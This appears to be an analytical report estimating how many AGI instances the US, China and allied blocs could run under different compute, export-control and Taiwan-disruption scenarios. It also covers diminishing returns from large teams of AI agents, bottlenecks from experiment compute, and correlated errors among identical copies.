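The total is based on the AI Futures Project's forecast for AI 2027, but with slower growth. A shortage of the few machines that can print the finest patterns on chips is projected to reduce annual growth from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. The estimate for Europe is the sum of existing and announced data centres, assuming that companies build most of the announced ones. Europe's share would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall as other regions grew faster. The figure for other countries is based on announcements such as those in the Gulf and India. China's 15% share is based on unpublished work by the AI Futures Project.

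Unlike most figures here, these shares are measured in gigawatts, which makes China's look larger. Chinese chips use more electricity for the same computation, so China now has about 11% of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e. If the difference in efficiency stayed the same, the forecast share of 15% of gigawatts in 2031 would be about 7% of H100e, a much smaller rise in Chinese computing power than the 15% figure suggests.

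China would struggle to reach even 7% if Epoch AI is right about Huawei. World capacity would be about 12 times as large in 2031 as at the start of 2026, so nearly all the chips running in 2031 would be new. To have 7% of them, China would need roughly 7% of the chips sold over that period. If Huawei made only 1% as much compute as Nvidia, most of the rest would have to come from imports, smuggling or other Chinese manufacturers. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production or a deal between the US and Chinese governments could change this. Without either, China's share, measured in H100e, seems more likely to fall than to rise over the next two years.

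The forecast also has a version in which Europe decides in 2026 to build much more and reaches a 15% share by 2031. Most of the gain would come from the United States, whose share would be about 9 percentage points lower, while China's would be 1.5 points lower. World capacity would stay the same, because chip factories already produce about as much as they can. Europe would have to persuade American companies to build there, or get chips that would otherwise go to the United States.

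*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 9 times as much AI compute as China. Customs records imply a ratio of 7 to 1, while ownership figures that exclude smuggled chips give roughly 15 to 1. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, because several American labs share their country's chips.

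## How many instances each bloc could run if access is split

In late 2026, an AGI limited to chips in the United States could run about 28 million instances at once, and one limited to chips in China could run about 4 million. These figures treat each country as a bloc, meaning a country or group of countries whose compute is open to only one model or developer.

### Six cases

These estimates use the same assumptions as the worldwide estimate, including that 40 million H100e are in operation and 45% of available compute is used for inference. A million H100e can then run about 960,000 instances. The range for human-equivalents comes from METR's software tasks.

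According to customs records, 72% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, 10% is in China and 18% is everywhere else. The share of that 18% in countries allied with the United States is a guess. Europe has about 5%, and the table uses an assumed 5% for Japan, Canada, South Korea and other allies combined. That leaves 8% in countries that belong to neither bloc, such as India and the Gulf states.

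| Case | Share of world compute | Instances | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model on all the world's AI compute | 100% | 39 million | 15–145 million |
| US model on US and allied compute | 82% | 32 million | 12–119 million |
| US model on US compute only | 72% | 28 million | 10–104 million |
| Chinese model on Chinese compute | 10% | 3.9 million | 1.5–14 million |
| Allied group's own model on allied compute | 10% | 3.9 million | 1.5–14 million |
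| US-allied bloc and China, each with its own model | 92% | 35 million | 13–133 million |

The first row is a ceiling, since some chips will always be doing other work.

The brain anchor gives the same proportions. If each of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 ran one AGI, the United States could run about 14 million, China 2 million and all other countries 4 million.

An American model restricted to domestic chips would therefore lose 28% of its possible instances, or 18% if it could also use allied chips. A Chinese model restricted to domestic chips would lose 90%. If the number of instances the world can run grows 7.5-fold per year, growth would make up the American model's loss in about two months. Making up the Chinese model's loss would take more than a year, even if China's compute grew as fast as the world's.

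The ratio between the two countries is easier to estimate than the number of instances each could run. An error in the compute per instance changes every row by the same factor, so the United States could run about seven times as many instances as China however much compute each instance needs.

An allied group that wanted its own AGI would probably have enough compute to train one. Its 4 million H100e would be more than half of what OpenAI probably has, and about eleven times what GPT-6 Astra's training run seems to have needed. But the chips are spread across many countries and many small data centres, and American companies own a good part of them.

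### Who controls the instances

If the US-allied bloc and China each had an AGI, they could together run about 35 million instances, compared with 39 million if a single model ran on all the world's compute. The other 3 million or so could run in countries outside both blocs, and most of them probably would, because chip owners there could rent their chips to either side.

Splitting access affects who controls the instances but barely changes how many exist. If one American model ran everywhere, its developer or the American government could in principle stop all 39 million instances. With separate American and Chinese models, an American order to pause would leave nearly 4 million Chinese instances running.

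Multiplying the AGI population by the number of AGI projects, as Stewart Hunter and Taylor suggest, works only if each new project brings as much compute as the first. A Chinese project with 2.7 million H100e would add about 40% to the population of an American developer with 7 million. Once AGIs occupy all the world's chips, another project doesn't increase the total, because it can only use chips taken from other AGIs.

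### What could change the ratio

The ratio is seven to one if both countries' AGIs need the same amount of compute per instance and run on equally good chips. If the Chinese AGI needed half as much compute per instance, the ratio would fall to 3.6 to one.

Chinese developers already sell models that are cheap to run, but those models are less capable than the best American ones. A large difference in efficiency between equally capable models would be hard to maintain. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a reply to readers of AI 2027, points out that companies learn a lot about a rival's methods by using its model, reading its papers and hiring its researchers.

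China could also use more of its compute for inference. If it stole a finished AGI and did no training of its own, it could run 8.6 million instances instead of 3.9 million, which would make the ratio about 3.2.

Chip quality could move the ratio either way. Nvidia's H20s have a lot of memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed. Because China has many of them, it had about 16% of the world's bandwidth at the end of 2025, assuming its other chips have as much bandwidth relative to their speed as chips elsewhere. Measured by bandwidth, the ratio was only about four to one. China's advantage from the H20s is shrinking, because the world's stock has grown about 2.5-fold since then and China stopped importing large numbers of H20s in 2025.

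On the other hand, much of China's compute comes from Huawei chips, and Epoch AI warns that their rated speeds may not reflect how they perform in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, so Chinese developers will probably prefer to train on Western chips for at least a few more years. China also has few of the large Blackwell racks that do best in tests with AI agents, apart from smuggled ones. If half of China's compute were only a quarter as good at running agents as its rated speed implies, the ratio would be between 11 and 12.

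American policy matters about as much. Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese companies can use, including chips they rent abroad. In its first scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the big US cloud providers. In its second, the United States strictly enforces its controls and stops licensing H200 sales to China.

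| Assumption | US compute or instances per Chinese one |
|---|---|
| Equal models and chips, late 2026 | 7 |
| Chinese AGI needs half the compute per instance | 3.6 |
| China runs a stolen AGI and trains nothing | 3.2 |
| Memory bandwidth counts instead of arithmetic, end of 2025 | 4 |
| Half of China's compute is a quarter as good for agents | 11–12 |
| Rhodium Group, deals with China, 2030 | 3 or 5 |
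| Rhodium Group, strict enforcement, 2027 | 12 |
| Rhodium Group, strict enforcement, 2030 | 5 or 17 |

Each pair of numbers for 2030 depends on how much China increases its own chip production. Chinese output matters most under strict enforcement, because Chinese factories would then supply nearly all of the country's new chips. Even at the lowest ratio in the table, the United States could run three times as many instances as China.

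### Countries and projects in AI 2027

AI 2027 describes a much closer race than a seven-to-one ratio would suggest. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028, partly by stealing American methods and finished models. Many readers thought this underestimated China. The AI Futures Project answered that China would lose because it is short of compute.

It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and projected that these shares would stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were reportedly spending a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive. By those figures, American companies were adding about 6.4 times as much compute, so China was not catching up.

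Yet the best model will come from a single developer, and splitting chips among rival companies leaves each with much less compute. The project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute (not all of it used for AI), OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China starts pooling its chips in 2026, and a single national effort eventually has 10% of the world's compute. American chips stay divided among companies, but the leading company still grows to 15% or 20%. That is only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese effort has, although the United States has five times as much as China.

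Dean forecasts an even smaller gap, with the Chinese project holding 12% of the world's compute, or about 12 million H100e, at the end of 2027. Dean expects the leading American company to run about 600,000 AI researchers on 6% of its compute in the last quarter of 2027. A Chinese project that used the same share of its own compute, on equally good chips, could run about 480,000. In practice it would run fewer, because Dean expects Chinese-made chips to be about three years behind Nvidia's.

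The leading company uses only part of the American total, though. In Dean's forecast, five American developers together use 65% of the world's compute, more than five times as much as the Chinese project.

Pooling Chinese companies' chips in a national project would hardly change how many AGIs the country could run. It wouldn't add any chips, and instances don't have to be near each other, so the companies could all run the same model in their own data centres. Pooling matters more for building the AGI, because training runs and experiments need a lot of compute under one developer's control.

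The AI Futures Project does not think China's larger supply of researchers could make up for its lack of chips, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model, a 1,000-fold increase in research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, so the project says a Chinese advantage of two to four times would make little difference. This seems to understate the effect. If speed follows a power law that fits those two numbers, twice as much talent makes progress 1.4 times as fast and four times as much makes it 1.9 times as fast, which could matter in a race decided by a few months. The project's stronger point is that China may not have such an advantage, since the United States attracts researchers from all over the world.

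Data from 2026 support some of these assumptions better than others:

| Assumption made in 2025 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|
| US 75%, China 15%, others 10% | 72%, 10% and 18%, from customs records |
| US leader uses 15% to 20% of world compute | OpenAI probably uses about 17% |
| China starts pooling its compute in 2026 | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot still build competing models |
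| The US enforces its chip controls poorly | Largely true until November |
| Chinese chipmakers can't catch up by 2027 | Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia |
| Chinese models are 3 to 6 months behind | Amodei estimates 6 to 12 months |

The scenario's forecast for the leading American company looks very accurate so far, but its forecast for China was probably too high. In the scenario, the national project pools two thirds of Chinese compute. Two thirds of China's 10% share of world compute is 2.7 million H100e, and OpenAI probably has about 2.6 times as much. OpenAI's lead would be less than two to one only if China pooled almost all of its compute.

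Even if nobody pools, the gap between projects is smaller than the gap between countries, at about 3.5 to 1 by Parrack's estimate.

The AI Futures Project admits its argument depends on timing. It agrees that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period comes in the 2030s instead of 2027 or 2028, because China may be making large numbers of advanced chips by then and has plenty of electricity to run them. It thinks strict controls on chipmaking equipment could delay this until the late 2030s.

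### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, describes what happens if the United States does or doesn't protect its lead in compute. The company expects that by 2028 AI systems will be capable enough to transform economies and the military balance.

In the first scenario, the American government stops chip smuggling, blocks Chinese access to American chips in other countries, and tightens controls on chipmaking equipment. It also disrupts distillation by Chinese labs, which Anthropic accuses of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the lead is growing.

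In the second scenario, the government leaves these loopholes open or relaxes the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI quickly at home, while Huawei and Alibaba build data centres abroad, especially in poorer countries. China can export its own older chips because it meets demand at home with American chips that it buys, smuggles or rents.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation of how many AI systems each country could run, though Anthropic does not make this estimate itself. A study it cites found that stronger restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Suppose the United States develops AGI a year before China and can run 28 million instances at first. If that number grows 7.5-fold over the year, the United States could run about 210 million instances by the time China could run its first 19 million.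 At these growth rates, a lead of a year or two matters at least as much as the difference in compute.

The exports in the second scenario could also matter a great deal to China. Access to the 8% of the world's compute in countries outside both blocs would allow 80% more instances of a Chinese model, but only 10% more of an American model that could already use allied chips.

Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, which include laws against distillation, tighter limits on rivals' access to chips, and government help in exporting American AI. That doesn't make its figures wrong, and others had already distinguished between having good models and having the compute to run them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025, but that the United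 States would still have far more compute. The prediction about models was too early, since Anthropic and other observers still put American models at least several months ahead in 2026.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding criticized the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Amodei had written in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Ding noted that the date had since moved to 2028. He also objected to the assumption that a country with a good model would quickly benefit from it. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at only half the American rate. Ding thinks many outcomes are plausible between American leadership and authoritarian control of AI.

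A reader replied that Ding's post hardly considers that AI might improve massively in a short time. The criticism is fair, especially after the progress of 2026. Still, Ding and the AI Futures Project agree that export controls look less useful if AI takes a decade or more to have its main effects. Ding adds that the controls may encourage China to develop its own advanced chips, which would be ready when they mattered.

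### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, want democracies to build AI infrastructure together. They argue that no democracy can build all of it alone, even the United States, where permitting rules, local opposition and a shortage of grid capacity increasingly hold up construction. In their financial model, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among ten countries as a place to build a data centre.

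They propose that members approve each other's data centre investments faster and invest jointly in parts of the supply chain where they depend on other countries, such as critical minerals. Members would also research AI safety and security together, and share standards for transparency and incident reporting. The aim is to move the balance of AI development toward democracies without speeding it up overall.

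Allies would gain much more access to compute from such a coalition than the United States would. Adding allied chips to American ones would raise the number of instances of an American model that could run from 28 million to 32 million. An allied group's own model could go from 3.9 million instances to 32 million if it could use all the bloc's chips. However, the proposal doesn't guarantee anything close to that much access. Faster permits would put more chips in allied countries, but the companies that owned the chips would still choose which models to run.

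Chip factories are already near their limit, so more data centres in Europe or Asia would mostly change where instances run and add few to the world total. But if a shortage of electricity or sites in the United States left new chips unused, spare capacity in allied countries would let more AGIs run.

US allies are far behind the United States in building large AI data centres. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200s by December, enough for about 240,000 AGI instances on the assumptions used here. Also in June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for "AI gigafactories", but a year later nobody had started building one.

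Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* gives another reason for a coalition. It argues that the United States cannot match China's scale alone, and that shared security standards could create a market outside China large enough for allied companies to invest and compete. The argument applies to networks, sensors and other equipment as well as to AI chips, where the United States is far ahead of China.

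Ding's criticism of separate American and Chinese AI systems applies to the coalition too. He points out that the American company Perplexity has let its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. If companies in member countries can run any model they like, a coalition could build most of the world's data centres and many of them could still run Chinese models. A strictly democratic coalition would also exclude the United Arab Emirates, which builds data centres quickly.

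### Models that cross borders

A model's weights can be moved to another country in hours, while moving millions of chips takes months and is easy for governments to notice. The estimates by bloc therefore hold only while developers and governments keep the weights from leaving the bloc.

Theft would help China most at the beginning. A stolen American AGI could run on chips already in China, so the number of Chinese instances could go from zero to several million within weeks. That would eliminate an American lead of 12 to 24 months, like the one in Anthropic's first scenario. The United States could still run several times as many instances, because theft would not give China any more chips.

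If a Chinese developer published its AGI, American companies could run it on American chips. The model could then have up to 39 million instances, but China would control only a tenth of them, and the developer could not switch off the rest. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, which makes publication less likely than it was a year or two ago.

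### Chips that another government could cut off

About 8% of the world's AI compute belongs to American companies but is in other countries. It could run about 3 million AGI instances. Either the American government or the host government could stop them, but neither could be sure of keeping them running if the other objected.

This would be a serious problem for an allied group with its own AGI. If American companies own the same share of the chips in allied countries as in the rest of the world outside the United States and China, the group has only about 2.2 million H100e that American companies don't own. Those could run about 2.2 million instances, a little over half of the 3.9 million in the table.

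Chinese companies' access to the chips they rent abroad depends on foreign governments. The lowest estimate of this rented compute at the end of 2025 is 670,000 H100e, enough to run about 650,000 instances, a sixth of what the chips in China could run. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia.

The American government acted twice in 2026 to restrict this compute. On 31 May it issued guidance that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent company there, wherever the chips are going (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*). The requirement dated from 2023, but many companies were unsure whether it still applied after the Trump administration stopped enforcing a related rule in May 2025. The Next Web's *US moves to close the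 loophole letting Nvidia’s top chips reach Chinese* reports an industry estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in the meantime.

The guidance did not tell data centres to switch those chips off, and it let suppliers keep servicing them. November's rule restricts remote access as well as sales. But a country that already has the chips can often keep using them for years after the United States stops selling it more. Chips inside China are the most secure for a Chinese AGI, because the United States can't order anyone there to turn them off.

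### A halt in chip supply from Taiwan

A commenter on *Why America Wins* was surprised that AI 2027 does not consider a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A war or blockade there could stop most of the supply of new AI chips.

If the stock of chips would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold per year, a complete halt in new chips would leave the world with 60% fewer instances after one year than it would have had, and 84% fewer after two. The number of instances could still rise as developers found ways to run each one on less compute. If efficiency improved threefold per year, 39 million instances would become about 120 million after one year, compared with 290 million if new chips had also kept arriving.

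The United States would lose the most future instances, because it gets more than 70% of new compute. The ratio of American to Chinese compute might shift slightly in China's favour. If Huawei could still make 900,000 H100e in a year and nobody else made any, the ratio would fall from 7.2 to 5.9. But Huawei might not manage this, since it has relied on wafers from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

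China's economy as a whole seems to be at greater risk if access is split. Epoch AI traced chips through input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, and estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. This doesn't measure how many AGIs either country would lose, because a shortage of imported chips could disrupt factories that make phones, cars and machinery while AI data centres continue to work normally.

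A similar estimate, published by Insurance Journal (2026), is that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's GDP by 11% in the first year and America's by 6.6%. Some American allies would lose more, with GDP falling by 23% in South Korea and 14.7% in Japan. Those countries would find it hard to pay for new data centres even once chips became available again.

Although China is more exposed, RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that Taiwan's dominance of chipmaking may give China an advantage, because the United States has no good response to either a peaceful or a contested unification. Peaceful unification could change the population of AGIs more than a war would. If the factories kept working under Chinese control and supply kept growing at its current rate, China could decide who got the chips that would make up 60% of the world's AI compute a year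 later. But the United States and its allies could reduce the factories' output, because they supply equipment the factories need.

China could also slow American chip production without attacking Taiwan. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers come from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Like a war over Taiwan, a ban on exporting rare earths would leave existing AGIs running but reduce how many could be added.

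## Whether more instances would do proportionally more work

The United States could run about seven times as many AGI instances as China, but they would not necessarily do seven times as much work. Instances doing separate jobs, such as translating different documents, might come close to that if there were enough jobs. Instances working on one problem have to divide it up, wait for each other and combine their results, so each extra one usually adds less than the last.

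### The standard formula

Economists often describe diminishing returns to parallel work with a power law:

**output = constant × N^λ**

N is the number of workers, which here are instances. Doubling the number of instances doubles the work done if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is below 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's effort.

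| Increase in instances | Output if λ = 0.5 | If λ = 0.8 | If λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.7-fold | 7-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 6.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 40-fold | 100-fold |

A country with seven times as many instances as another would therefore do 2.6 times as much work if λ = 0.5 and 4.7 times as much if λ = 0.8. To do seven times as much work, it would need 49 times as many instances if λ = 0.5, or 11 times as many if λ = 0.8.

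Research on innovation doesn't settle which value is closer. λ is hard to measure by itself, because progress can slow either when researchers duplicate work or when the remaining ideas are harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a second parameter, φ, for how the difficulty of finding ideas changes. They cite earlier work that found mixed evidence on whether the ratio λ/(1 − φ) exceeds 1. Even an exact value for this ratio wouldn't determine λ. For example, a ratio of 1 fits both λ = 0.5 with φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8 with φ = 0.2.

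The AI Futures Project's model assumes that 1,000 times as much research talent speeds up progress 25-fold, which implies a λ of about 0.47. Findings from human groups are mixed. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that wages and patents grow slightly faster than a city's population, with an exponent of about 1.15. It also cites two studies of open-source software, one of which found that larger teams were more productive per person and the other that they were less productive. The exponent of 1.15 is probably too high for AGIs, because large cities attract talented people, an effect that would not apply to identical copies of an AGI. The λ values of 0.5 and 0.8 are best treated as illustrations.

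### Experiments on teams of AI agents

Tests of AI agents working in teams give more direct evidence, though most of the teams had fewer than ten members.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of AI agents with single agents given the same total compute, across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Teams did 0.3% worse on average, but results varied widely. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better on financial analysis, where one agent could follow regulatory news while another read company filings. Teams whose members could not communicate did 70% worse on a planning task in the game Minecraft. To craft a wall in that task, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it, while a team with a coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent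 could already see. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

This shows that dividing a fixed amount of compute often doesn't help. It is weaker evidence about larger populations, which have more compute as well as more instances. The Avalon-M1 experiments are more relevant there because the larger teams used more compute. Zarov and colleagues trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as an organisation, in which a "CEO" agent could hire up to eight specialists.

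| Test | One agent | Up to 2 hires | Up to 4 hires | Up to 8 hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 30.3% | 34.2% | 37.0% |
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8% | 43.7% | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Difficult software fixes (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5% | 35.3% | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 41.6% |

The largest teams usually wrote four to eight times as many tokens as a single agent. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent write as many tokens as a team, it achieved about four fifths of the team's gain but took three times as long. Most of the improvement therefore came from extra computation, and a team's main advantage was speed.

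They also found that lines of code grew as N^0.41, where N is the number of specialists. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification. At those rates, seven times as many specialists would write 3.6 times as much code on open-ended tasks and 1.8 times as much on fixed ones. But lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and the exponents may be too low because N leaves out the CEO. If output were exactly proportional to the size of the whole team, including the CEO, this method would still give an exponent of about 0.73 rather than 1.

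Part of the loss came from coordination, which took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. Training seems to help agents cooperate. Two other models, which lacked this training, each scored lower as eight-hire organisations than as single agents on 12 of 16 benchmarks. An AGI that had practised working in large teams might have a higher λ than today's agents.

In other experiments, the best team size was also small. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested teams of one to eight copies of older open models, with each copy reading everything the others had written. As teams grew, token use rose with the square of team size, and the larger models' accuracy typically rose and then fell. On one abstract algebra test, accuracy was 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*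 (2026) reports that teams of up to seven generally did better on research tasks as they grew, but a team of three sometimes beat a team of five.

Coding depends heavily on how the work is divided. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave one to five agents 20 programming subtasks and varied how many depended on earlier ones. They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a formula for the greatest speedup that parallel computing can achieve:

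**speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)**

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel. Five agents can work at most 3.6 times as fast as one if p is 90%, and 1.2 times as fast if p is 20%. Teams gained most on the highly parallel tasks, though less than the formula allows, and almost nothing on the highly serial ones.

Dividing work poorly also wastes money. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), giving each agent separate files raised costs by 60% on one benchmark without improving the code. Dividing the work by dependencies between parts of the code improved quality and speed and reduced cost. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that on one project, eight agents changed more files than smaller teams did, but the manager agent divided the work less carefully and progress became less stable.

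The problem persists with newer models. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams of agents on building software, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons.

There is much less evidence about large teams. According to Zarov and colleagues, Anthropic tested teams of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks and found that scores kept rising, with diminishing returns. OpenAI used far more agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated proof that they can. The group that produced it had about 10,000 agents running at once, and TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics'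 hardest* (2026) reports that it took 88 hours. If all 10,000 ran throughout, their combined running time totaled about 100 years. Very large teams can evidently solve hard problems, but OpenAI didn't try a single agent, so the result doesn't show how much team size mattered. Researchers also chose which version of the problem each group worked on and passed ideas between groups.

Millions of AGIs would be harder to manage as equals than as tools. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one sends another a clear request and gets back a result. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

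### Bottlenecks outside the instances

Some steps take the same time however many instances there are. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for people to approve decisions, unlimited instances could make the project at most ten times faster, by Amdahl's law. This limit would not appear in a power law, in which output keeps growing as instances are added.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to human judgement. In its model, AI agents do the routine parts of a job in parallel, but a person has to make any new decisions. Adding agents doesn't speed up those decisions, but it lets people take on more routine projects at once, so total output can still rise. This is a mathematical model rather than an experiment. An AGI that could make the new decisions itself would remove much of the bottleneck, unless laws or customers required a person's approval.

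Physical work would be harder to avoid. Ten times as many AGIs could design ten times as many drugs, but patients would still take months to respond to treatment, and hospitals could not run ten times as many trials without more staff. Software AGIs could also design factories faster than workers could build them.

Demand can also run out. A company needs only one set of annual accounts, however many AGIs could prepare them. Lower prices would create new demand, but customers might take years to find uses for tens of millions of additional workers. Until then, extra instances would do less valuable work or sit idle.

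### Whether experiments would hold back AI research

The most disputed bottleneck is the compute AI researchers need for experiments. Dean expects that in late 2027 the leading company will use nearly six times as much compute on experiments as on running its AI researchers.

Optimists about automated research think more researchers can make up for scarce compute by designing experiments more carefully, choosing the most promising ones and learning more from small tests. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test ideas on a large scale, and that better thinking can't replace these tests.

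Whitfill and Wu describe the disagreement using a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Researchers and compute can largely replace each other if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either limits how much the other can contribute. The table shows how much research effort increases if a company adds AI researchers but no compute for experiments, using Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weight on both inputs.

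| AI researchers | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 2.0 times | 266 times |

If σ is 0.5, research effort can never more than double.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which supports the optimists. But the leading models also got much bigger, so experiments at nearly full scale became more expensive even though each operation cost less. Allowing for this gave a σ of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

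Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. The authors had only 27 observations and had to assume that compute for research was always a third of compute for training. They acknowledge that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI imply that research and other development used about nine times as much compute as final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would bias the results only if the true ratio changed over time, but nobody has shown that it stayed constant.

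The answer greatly affects whether an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI faster and faster, could happen. Whitfill and Wu find one plausible without additional compute if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could start one, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves this bottleneck out of its model, so it doesn't test whether the need for experiments would prevent an explosion.

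So far, AI has sped up AI research only modestly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that AI has not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. A shortage of compute may not be the reason, since the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers.

The dispute matters less for comparisons between countries. A country with seven times as much compute as another can run seven times as many AI researchers and still give each of them the same amount of compute for experiments. A shortage of compute for experiments would matter most if the number of instances grew faster than the available compute, for example because better algorithms reduced the compute needed to run each instance.

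### What copies have that human workers lack

A company that wants another excellent engineer has to find one or spend years training one. If its engineers were AGIs, it could copy its best one within minutes, making as many copies as its chips could run, and every copy would start with the same skill.

Copies could also share what they learn. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom suggests collecting these lessons, training the model on them perhaps once an hour and sending the update to every instance. A commenter suggests that each instance could report only new or difficult cases, a few kilobytes of text at a time, to a central group of a few thousand chips. Those chips would keep training the model and send out updates of a few megabytes. Epoch AI also expects that millions of digital workers sharing knowledge could learn missing skills very quickly.

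Another commenter doubted that one model could learn everything. Training a model on one task often makes it slightly worse at others, so a million copies might do better if they specialised. Specialists with different weights could no longer share every update, but groups of them could still share updates among themselves, which would keep much of the advantage of sharing.

The weakness of identical copies is that they tend to make the same mistakes. If N agents answer the same question and their answers have an average correlation of ρ, together they provide as much evidence as this many independent agents:

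**effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)**

If the correlation ρ is only 0.1, a million copies provide no more evidence than ten independent agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found much higher correlations. They had up to 30 copies of a small model answer questions and then debate their answers, and the debating teams were only as diverse as about 1.2 to 1.8 independent agents. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the correlation was about 0.97 before the copies had seen each other's answers.

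In their tests, changing how the agents communicated did not remove this limit, but mixing different models raised it. A world with several competing AGIs might therefore catch errors that a single model running everywhere would miss. The formula applies to copies checking the same answer, so it doesn't limit how many different documents the copies can translate. However, if one copy makes an error in one document, the same error may appear in millions of others.

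### Comparison with human workforces

The table compares three AGI populations with human groups that writers often use as yardsticks. The AGI populations are in human-equivalents, using the range from METR's software tasks. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI companies have about 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers, and that the world's largest employer has 2.1 million. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers.

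| Human group | Chinese model on Chinese compute (1.5–14 million) | US model on US compute (10–104 million) | One model on all the world's compute (15–145 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies' staff | 150–1,400 times | 1,000–10,400 times | 1,500–14,500 times |
| World's largest employer | 0.7–7 times | 5–50 times | 7–69 times |
| Full-time US workers (135 million) | 1–10% | 7–77% | 11–107% |
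| World's workers | 0.04–0.4% | 0.3–3% | 0.4–4% |

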